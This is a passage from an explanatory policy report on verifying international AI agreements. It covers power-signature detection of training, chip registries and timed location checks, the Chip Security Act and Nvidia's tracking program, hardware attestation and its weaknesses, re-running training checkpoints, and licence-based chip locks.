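| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |

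With a disguise that cuts the detection rate to 43 per cent, the share in the first row falls to 1.4 per cent.

Inspectors could check the flagged chips again. If errors on the two checks were independent, about 98 correct alarms and 94 false ones would remain. But a harmless program that resembles training would probably cause a false alarm both times.

Checking groups of chips would help more, because a large training run uses thousands at once. In a building with 1,000 chips doing only permitted work, inspectors would expect about 31 alarms and would rarely see more than 45. If 500 of the chips were secretly training, they would expect about 510. If only ten were, they would expect about 40, a number that could easily occur by chance. This calculation also assumes independent errors, but chips in the same building often run the same software, so one harmless program could set off alarms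 on all of them.

With one meter for the whole building, inspectors would not have to count alarms from individual chips. At the simulated rate of one false alarm in 1,000 daily tests, a treaty covering 1,000 data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. Inspectors could probably cope with this if they asked the operator for an explanation before accusing anyone, as the IAEA does when it finds an anomaly at a nuclear site. But the real rate would depend on how closely actual data centres resemble the simulation.

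### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from inference. The model writes many answers, a program grades them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through difficult problems. Most of the work is writing answers, which is inference.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured energy use during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Generating answers took 87 per cent of the energy used to train the largest reasoning model after it split off from its sister model. The chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each and worked just as they would for chatbot users. The chips that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers.

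A sensor on one of the answering chips would probably indicate inference, even though the chip was helping to train a model. The whole system's power draw might follow a slower cycle, but the October detector searched only for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. Neither the September nor the November recordings included reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would still have had a good chance of noticing Olmo 3, because training the base model took about 15 times as much energy as these later stages. They would have less evidence if a developer used reinforcement learning for a larger share of the training or started with someone else's published base model.

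Ordinary energy-saving measures could also cause detection errors. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that running 32 H100s at lower fixed frequencies during reinforcement learning reduced power draw in every phase, while the phases took about as long as before. If an operator made such a change after inspectors had recorded the declared work, the inspectors might have to record it again.

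A site may also be allowed to do some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a compute threshold. The October detector would detect these runs too, but could not show whether they were small enough to be legal. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting a site's total computation, but inspectors would then have to measure that total, which a power meter does poorly.

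## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

The number of chips at a site limits its total computation, so a verifier could count chips instead of measuring power. Two methods could show where the chips are. A registry lists every chip as it leaves the factory, and inspectors check that the chips are at the sites on the list. Location verification measures how quickly a chip responds to a message over the internet, which shows the maximum distance it could be from the server that sent it.

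The US government wants to know where advanced AI chips go so that it can enforce its export rules. Companies may not sell these chips to Chinese buyers without a licence, but smugglers have brought them into China anyway. In early December 2026, Congress was considering a law that would require some way of checking where exported chips are.

### Counting chips from the factory

A registry is feasible because very few factories make advanced chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A registry that started with TSMC's output would miss few new advanced chips.

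Inspectors would then compare the number of chips made with the number accounted for, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Suppose a factory ships 100,000 chips. Inspectors count 96,000 in data centres, and owners can show that another 3,000 are in transit or scrapped. The remaining 1,000 are missing, and the registry shows who last had them.

A registry of AI chips would have to be very accurate. A 1 per cent error in Epoch AI's count of the world's leading AI chips would be about 200,000 chips, while 10,000 are enough for a month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A new registry would also miss the million or so existing chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

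At a single site, inspectors can learn a lot from a sample. If 300 of a site's 10,000 registered chips are missing and inspectors look for 100 chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or 95 per cent. If only ten are missing, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who has sold off a large part of a shipment, but not against one who has sold a few chips.

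Inspectors can also look for signs that someone has interfered with a chip. CNAS suggests that where occasional inspections are possible, it could be enough for chips to show any tampering rather than make it impossible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

A chip registry depends on accurate information about buyers. CSIS notes that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through other companies. Even a complete list of those sales could have named the other companies as the customers instead of Huawei.

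### Timing a signed answer

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so

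distance ≤ 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is meant to be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 19 milliseconds by fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because even a radio signal, which travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, could cover no more than 1,500 km each way in that time.

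A smuggler can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than light. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer.

The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take detours, network equipment causes delays, and each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the limit. Using several servers gives a better estimate of the chip's location, because the chip has to be within the limit for each one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the proposed law, describes sending messages between a chip and a dozen or more servers.

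*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another supporter, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The chip would have to answer within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time to sign the answer, so the estimate looks optimistic unless a server is close by. Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip answered within 1.4 milliseconds.

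GPS would be more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that timing is precise enough for enforcing export rules and recommends combining it with a central registry.

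IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the real cost may be closer to the lower figure. Even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip if a million were exported, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

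### Where is the key?

The timing shows where the private key is, which is also where the chip is only if the key has never left the chip. If the key were copied elsewhere, an answer produced with that copy would show only the copy's location.

Physics therefore guarantees only part of the result. No signal can travel faster than light, but the link between key and chip depends on engineering, and the chip's owner may want to break it. Even so, extracting the key from one chip would let someone misrepresent only that chip's location.

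A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that new US rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Officials need records of customers as well as chips to enforce these rules.

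### How many chips reach China?

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. A 2025 CNAS study has the same median estimate, but its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Documented cases add up to far less than $5 billion. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes, less than 0.3 per cent of that figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, but those purchases do not prove smuggling. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion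 of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At that rate, the annual total would be $4 billion, although those months may have been unusually busy.

Criminal cases suggest that some shipments are very large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian news article, appears to describe the same case and says that prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending about $2.5 billion of servers. An indictment in November 2025 concerned chips that allegedly passed through Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, and they cover only activity that investigators noticed.

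Nvidia has played down the problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026, according to Infobae, the company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and the media had found was "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already had. But on 3 December Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he blamed "sources of leakages" in a complicated supply chain.

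Whether the amount is insignificant depends on the comparison. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million legally acquired chips to China. Another 140,000 would add about 13 per cent to that total, while 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent. But even 10,000 could matter for a rule on training if one developer had them all. Nvidia's statement also refers only to the diversion that people have found. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export rules, as extremely short of resources, so finding little diversion is weak evidence that little occurs.

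### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to verify where exported chips are, and to report credible signs of diversion to the government. The original version gave chipmakers 180 days to comply.

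The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. According to Rehman, who quotes the text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among about four kinds of check, including periodic inspections and timed messages. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that companies' own statements about their chips could count. Officials could therefore require frequent tests from independent servers or only a signed declaration.

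According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed messages were the cheapest of these options. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. If both judgements are right, officials would not have to choose between cost and security, except at sites without an internet connection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on the whole law from 2026 to 2031.

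The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

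Chip tracking can be feasible and still untested. The H100 demonstration shows that a chip can answer a timed message, but not how many chips in their permitted locations would fail the test if it were used on millions. If a million chips were tested daily and network trouble made one in a thousand fail, officials would get 1,000 false alarms a day. They could reduce that number by repeating the test or looking for whole data centres that failed. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials assess which methods work and what they cost, which would answer part of the industry's objection.

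By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The defence bill passes almost every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law. On 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the final text (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Congress had not yet agreed on the text.

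### Nvidia's own tracking tool

On 30 November, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a chip-monitoring program. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that companies specialising in AI computing must use the program to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

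Nvidia introduced the program in December 2025, mainly to help customers manage their data centres. According to TecnoAndroid, software on the customer's servers collects readings from the chips and sends them to an online service run by Nvidia. The program estimates location partly from network delays. For the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also includes attestation. It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation, so a dishonest operator can more easily falsify readings from those chips.

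In early November Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia already required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol in the program if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. The program was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

The program covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's count of leading chips, which includes other companies' chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts, which generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no stated penalties. Nvidia can still penalise a company effectively by refusing to sell to it.

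Customers choose whether to install the program, and those with nothing to hide will mostly accept a condition that gets them more chips, so the 100,000 covered chips are probably not the ones most at risk. Requiring all overseas cloud companies to install it would reach more of the customers who would otherwise refuse, but still not a smuggler who never becomes a direct customer. Huang told senators that the chips in China came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

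### Would tracking be another Clipper chip?

In August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post opposing built-in controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning and argued that hidden access gives attackers a weakness to exploit and destroys customers' trust.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act requires no such control. The bill states that nobody may interpret it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The group also argues that location verification differs from Clipper because it needs a software update instead of a new chip, it cannot read the user's data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper relied on a secret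 cipher.

The bill's supporters are right on the main point. Nvidia's argument is about disabling chips and reading secrets, and the bill requires neither. Nvidia also misapplies the history of the Clipper chip. It says the chip's flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, but the flaw Blaze found shut out the police and did not endanger users.

But in their reply, the supporters quote Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and leave out the word "optional" at the start of Nvidia's sentence. A legally required feature would not be optional. And if owners really control the software, as this reassurance about privacy implies, they can switch it off, which limits enforcement.

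Another security concern, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, is that location verification could introduce new vulnerabilities into the systems that use the chips. Any program that communicates with an outside server does give attackers another possible target. But Nvidia now requires some of its customers to run such a program, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable when it designs the software itself.

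The comparison with Clipper is strongest on trust. Some foreign customers may be as wary of an American chip that reports its location as they had reason to be of Clipper, and Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. But substitutes are harder to find than they were for Clipper, because a developer who dislikes tracked chips needs another supplier of very fast ones. Transformer described Huawei and other Chinese makers as far behind in quality and scale, although China was trying to catch up. The more China catches up, the more customers a tracking rule could drive away from American companies without limiting what those customers can compute.

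### Finding a chip and disabling it

Under the Chip Security Act, a chip found in Shenzhen would keep working, because location verification only detects where a chip is. American officials cannot seize a chip in China, but they can prosecute the people who sent it there and stop further sales to the buyer.

Tracking is more useful the sooner officials learn that chips have been smuggled. If servers check chips once a month, a developer with 10,000 smuggled H100s could nearly finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run before the next check. Daily checks would warn officials sooner but would not stop the run. Tracking is more likely to discourage resellers, who want to keep buying chips and can go to prison, than to hinder a developer who already has them.

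Foster wanted to include a restriction from the beginning. His 2025 plan, as described by Reuters, was to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Infobae reports that he intends to propose the restriction next year, in a bill that would require advanced chips to have operating licences and to check them before going online.

Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that some policy experts feared tracking would lead to more intrusive controls on chips. They have some grounds for this, since Foster, one of the tracking bill's sponsors, wants to go further. But Congress would have to pass a separate law to require such controls, and a location system that cannot affect a chip's work would not by itself let anyone switch the chip off.

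### When a chip does not answer

If a chip can stay offline, a smuggler can avoid location verification without having to defeat it. The method works only when the chip responds, whereas an underground explosion can be detected without the cooperation of whoever set it off. How strongly a missing response suggests smuggling depends on how often chips that haven't been smuggled also fail to respond.

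Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips have been smuggled into China and none of them responds to messages. The table shows what share of unanswered messages would have been sent to smuggled chips.

| Honest chips that do not answer | Unanswered: smuggled | Unanswered: honest | Share that are smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |

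A missing answer is good evidence that something is wrong if only 0.1 per cent of chips fail to answer for innocent reasons, but at 5 per cent it is just a reason to telephone the owner. Officials can reduce innocent failures by allowing several days for an answer and by having owners report broken chips and planned moves. They also need a registry of which chips exist and who should have them, so that they can notice when one fails to answer.

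Some legitimate sites can't respond to location checks because they are not connected to the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill would let such sites use inspections or certificates from American companies instead. If owners must arrange this in advance, a missing response from any other site is still suspicious. Otherwise, owners could explain away missing chips by claiming the exemption afterwards.

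Companies also move large numbers of chips for legitimate reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract for 68.4 MW of data-centre capacity, enough for about 68,000 H100s at one kilowatt per chip. If that many chips stopped responding, officials would need to find out where they went before treating it as smuggling.

A refused inspection is harder to explain than a network failure, because someone has to decide to refuse. Huang testified that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. The Los Angeles Times dates this to the summer of 2025. The Commerce Department also blacklisted the company in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof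 that it smuggled chips. Weeks earlier, he had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips in Megaspeed's deployments, but a count covers only the chips that inspectors get to see. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed because it couldn't confirm where the chips were, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they had gone to China.

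## Can an AI chip be trusted to report its own work?

A location check can show that a chip is in a particular data centre, but not what it is doing there. With attestation, the chip would sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Cloud companies already use this to reassure customers who rent their machines. Under an AI treaty, other governments would have to rely on the statement to check on the machines' owners, who could open the case and tamper with the hardware.

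### From the factory to the signed report

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it works on AMD's server processors. Other makers' systems differ in detail but follow much the same steps:

1. At the factory, AMD sets tiny fuses in each processor. A small security processor on the chip derives a secret signing key from them, and AMD issues a certificate for the public key that checks its signatures.
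2. Before a customer's program starts, the security processor computes a measurement of it. This is a 384-bit number that works like a fingerprint, since changing a single character of the program gives a completely different number.
3. The security processor puts the measurement and the chip's identifier in a report and signs it with the secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificate and compares the measurement with the number it expected.

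As in a location check, the verifier can also send a random number for the chip to include, which rules out an old report.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine AMD processor loaded that exact program. But the verifier still has to trust AMD, which made the chip and issued the certificate. A cloud customer may not mind this, but in a treaty between the United States and China, one side would have to trust a company from the other.

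### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies a program without describing its behaviour. Asad and colleagues point out that if someone has hidden a back door in the program, the chip will still measure it correctly and sign a valid report. The verifier has to find out by other means whether the program is harmless.

Anyone can read a public program's code and compute its measurement, but AI developers keep their training software secret, so an inspector might have only a number supplied by the developer. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes running a public auditing program on the secret code inside a trusted execution environment and having the processor sign the result. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that verifiers decide in advance which audits they require. Imamura tried the method with an ordinary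 security scanner, but treaty verifiers would need to establish much more than whether the code contains common security mistakes. Rice's theorem also limits an auditing program, as it does any other checker.

To enforce a compute threshold, the verifier also needs to know how many operations the chip performed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses. But its engineers designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest of three proposed ways to meter a chip whose operator wants to cheat. Large training runs also use thousands of chips, and Ansari cites a 2024 report that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

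Even perfect reports cover only the chips that send them. A developer with 20,000 chips could declare 10,000, provide truthful reports from those, and train a secret model on the rest. Attestation therefore depends on a chip registry or some other way of finding undeclared chips.

### Keys taken from current servers

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic researchers with physical access to current servers recovered such keys in October 2025, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel's short notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD takes the same position.

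This is reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers. A bank that rents a server mainly fears bad software and dishonest employees, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's system treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but relies on the company not to tamper with the chip. Under an AI treaty, that company or its government would be the inspected party. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the users could be the attackers, a possibility that most work on chip security has not had to consider.

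The keys came from server processors rather than AI chips, but the result also matters for AI because the H100 relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's processor to check the H100's report.

Researchers have also shown that they could forge reports from AMD's first generation of these processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies. Companies find more flaws when they look harder, so that number does not show that security is getting worse. Updates can fix some of the flaws, but a flaw in the hardware usually remains until the owner replaces the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

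### How attestation differs from copy protection

An attesting chip, like a DVD player, holds a secret key inside hardware that its owner possesses. But attestation is in a better position than copy protection was on most of the other properties that made copy protection fail.

Film studios could not inspect millions of homes, but large data centres are few enough for inspectors to visit. Inspectors could also seal the equipment and take some chips away to examine. The owner would still keep the machines, but would have less privacy to experiment on them.

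Forging reports from many chips is also harder than copying a film many times, because the maker's certificate ties each key to the identifier of one chip. A developer who wants to hide work on 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys, or a flaw that all the chips share. If one person could recover a key in a day, 40 people would need about a working year to recover them all. A state could employ that many people, though any of them might reveal the scheme. This protection works only if the verifier checks the identifiers against a registry. If the verifier accepted a signature from any genuine chip, the developer could sign all 10,000 reports with one stolen key.

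A limit on training can tolerate a few forgeries. A hundred H100s with forged reports would need about eight years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cheating may leave more evidence too. A forged signature looks like a real one, but getting the signing key involves physical work on the server, which could break a seal. The secret training also draws power and occupies chips that are supposed to be doing something else. A broken seal is good evidence only if the site has strict rules about repairs, since seals would break routinely where technicians open servers every day.

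A developer can avoid attestation by using older chips that lack the feature, and millions of these chips are already in use.

### Hosting by a third party

Since these attacks require physical access, one remedy is to prove that a machine is in a building where nobody would carry them out. Ordinary attestation identifies the program but not the building. Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature, from a security chip that belongs to the data centre, and link it to the processor's report. They assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers' machines.

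*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) gets a similar result without the extra security chip. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every processor it manages, and the verifier checks that the identifier in a report matches one of those certificates. This works with processors from several makers, but the organisation has to guard its site and avoid buying hardware that has already been tampered with.

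Both schemes suit a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. They help much less when the host trains its own AI models, because the assurance then comes from the party under suspicion. For an AI treaty, the host would have to be neutral, perhaps a company in a third country or a site that both sides run together. Governments are unlikely to send their most valuable models there for months of training. They may more readily accept a neutral host for a small cluster that only checks work done elsewhere.

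### Seals, inspectors and cameras

The chips could instead stay where they are, inside tamper-evident enclosures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors, accompanied by the host's staff, routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures, as in nuclear inspections. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the equipment between visits.

This remedy works only if nobody can open and reseal an enclosure without leaving a mark, and if the owner cares about getting caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* distinguishes attackers who spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and those who attack openly. Seals can discourage the first two groups if inspectors visit often enough, but they won't stop a government that has decided to leave the treaty and no longer cares whether it is discovered.

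An enclosure could also respond to an intrusion by erasing the chip's keys or disabling the chip. A false alarm would then be expensive. If each of 10,000 chips had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, the site would average almost three false alarms a day. Enclosures also have to let out the chip's heat, and they make it harder to repair faulty equipment. A seal that only records an opening avoids most of the damage from false alarms, but it works only if inspectors come to check it.

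### Devices outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that on-chip checks have a built-in conflict, because the same chip has to both run AI models as fast as possible and provide evidence against its owner. Separate devices, such as power sensors and network taps (which record data passing along cables), can be simple and slow. Engineers can also add them to existing equipment and replace them if they find a flaw.

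*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a fingerprint of the data. An auditor can later choose some fingerprints and require the operator to send the matching data to a facility that checks it without revealing its contents to the auditor. If the operator has altered the data, its fingerprint will no longer match. The taps also block ways of hiding messages in the timing or format of the traffic.

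The aim is to prevent the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A secret model that can't leave the building is much less useful. But the taps cover only cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying storage devices out.

An inspected country would worry that such a device could spy on it or sabotage its computers. Cankaya and colleagues split the light in the optical fibres with parts that contain no electronics, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides use the same simple, published design, scan the devices and take some of them apart. This would take a lot of work, but is probably easier than getting two rival governments to trust an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

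### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating some of it. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's internal numbers, and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each. The developer also records which data it used and in what order. The verifier later picks a few stretches of the run, repeats each from its starting checkpoint, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

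Jia and colleagues proposed the basic technique in 2021. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit applied it to rules on large-scale training, including agreements between countries. Scher and Thiergart think it can verify nearly every property of a training run, including the model's design and data, because the developer hands over the whole record. To keep this record secret, both sides would have to trust the data centre where it is checked.

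A verifier cannot check a training run by repeating all of it from a new starting point. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training begins with random numbers, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different models. A short stretch from a saved checkpoint is repeatable except for small rounding differences. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in the last digit, and different chips add numbers in different orders. *OVIG* (2026) notes that an honest developer and an honest checker may therefore get slightly different results. The verifier has to allow enough difference to avoid accusing honest developers, but a wider margin could let someone hide small changes.

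Suppose a run consists of 1,000 stretches, the developer has falsified 100 of them, and the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random. The probability that it picks at least one false stretch is about

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995,

or 99.5 per cent. If only ten stretches are false, the probability is about 40 per cent. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 5 per cent would occupy 500 H100s for about 29 days, so the trusted data centre could be much smaller than the original.

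Mathematical proofs could in theory confirm a training run without revealing anything about it, but they are still very slow. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a system that takes up to a second for each update of a model with 10 million internal numbers, or parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Their own method creates a signed record of every update and only occasionally repeats one. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

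The results are encouraging, but the fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy the program's functions or alter it without spoiling the record. Makers of copy protection made a similar assumption about their customers. Liu and Sharma designed the method for checking scientific papers, where a cheat has much less to gain than a government would.

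Re-running has two further weaknesses. A developer may be able to invent a plausible record of training that never took place, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for extra tests to detect such forgeries. Re-running also cannot detect undeclared runs. To address this, Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and try to match each fingerprint to a declared run. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that this was one to five years away. It would again depend on accurate reports from the chip, although a cheater would have to tamper with many chips to be reasonably sure that the sample contained no evidence.

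### Licences and off-switches

Everything described so far detects violations, but an operating licence is a restriction because the chip does not work properly without one. In the scheme from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, the chip slows or stops once it has done the licensed amount of work. Each licence names one chip and carries a number, so the owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice.

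The chip can check a licence without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that sites that stay offline could receive new licences by physical delivery. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a cluster of 10,000 unlicensed H100s would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its server processors, which shows that licensing is commercially practical. But a customer who evades Intel's licence only saves some money, and a government might spend far more than such a customer would to unlock chips for a secret training run.

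Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to make unlocking much harder by putting thousands of small locks in each chip. Each lock controls some essential circuitry and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the lock has an allowance of zero and blocks its part of the chip.
2. The lock generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
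3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The lock checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, it blocks the circuitry again.

The locks hold no secret key. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of the H100.

Petrie argues that this reverses the attacker's usual advantage, because the attacker would have to defeat every lock, one by one, without damaging the chip. If a chip had 1,000 locks and an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of defeating each, the attacker would defeat them all on only about one chip in 23,000. But locks of the same design can share a flaw, in which case having more of them helps little. Petrie therefore suggests using several designs in each chip.

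More locks also don't protect the authority's signing key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, giving different batches of chips different keys, and requiring several parties to approve each licence. These measures partly conflict. Extra backups protect against destruction but give thieves more places to try, while requiring every government's approval lets any one of them shut down everybody's chips.

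According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disablement is that many governments would refuse to buy chips that let someone else switch off their data centres, because that power would be valuable in a trade dispute or a war. The licensing authority would also be an obvious target for spies and saboteurs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder version in which the inspected country issues its own licences from a small set of known chips. The verifier monitors communication with those chips, so it knows about every licence and can detect which chips are running. It cannot refuse a licence, which removes the foreign veto but also the ability to stop a violation.

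Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure would not stop a data centre at once. A month-long licence would give stolen chips enough time to finish a large training run.

### What exists in late 2026

Ansari rates physical inspections as possible now, but re-running declared training, secure metering on the chip and off-switches as still needing research and development. The table compares what people have built with what an AI treaty would still need.

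| Part | What exists | What an AI treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial products for server processors and the H100 | Protection against an owner with physical access |
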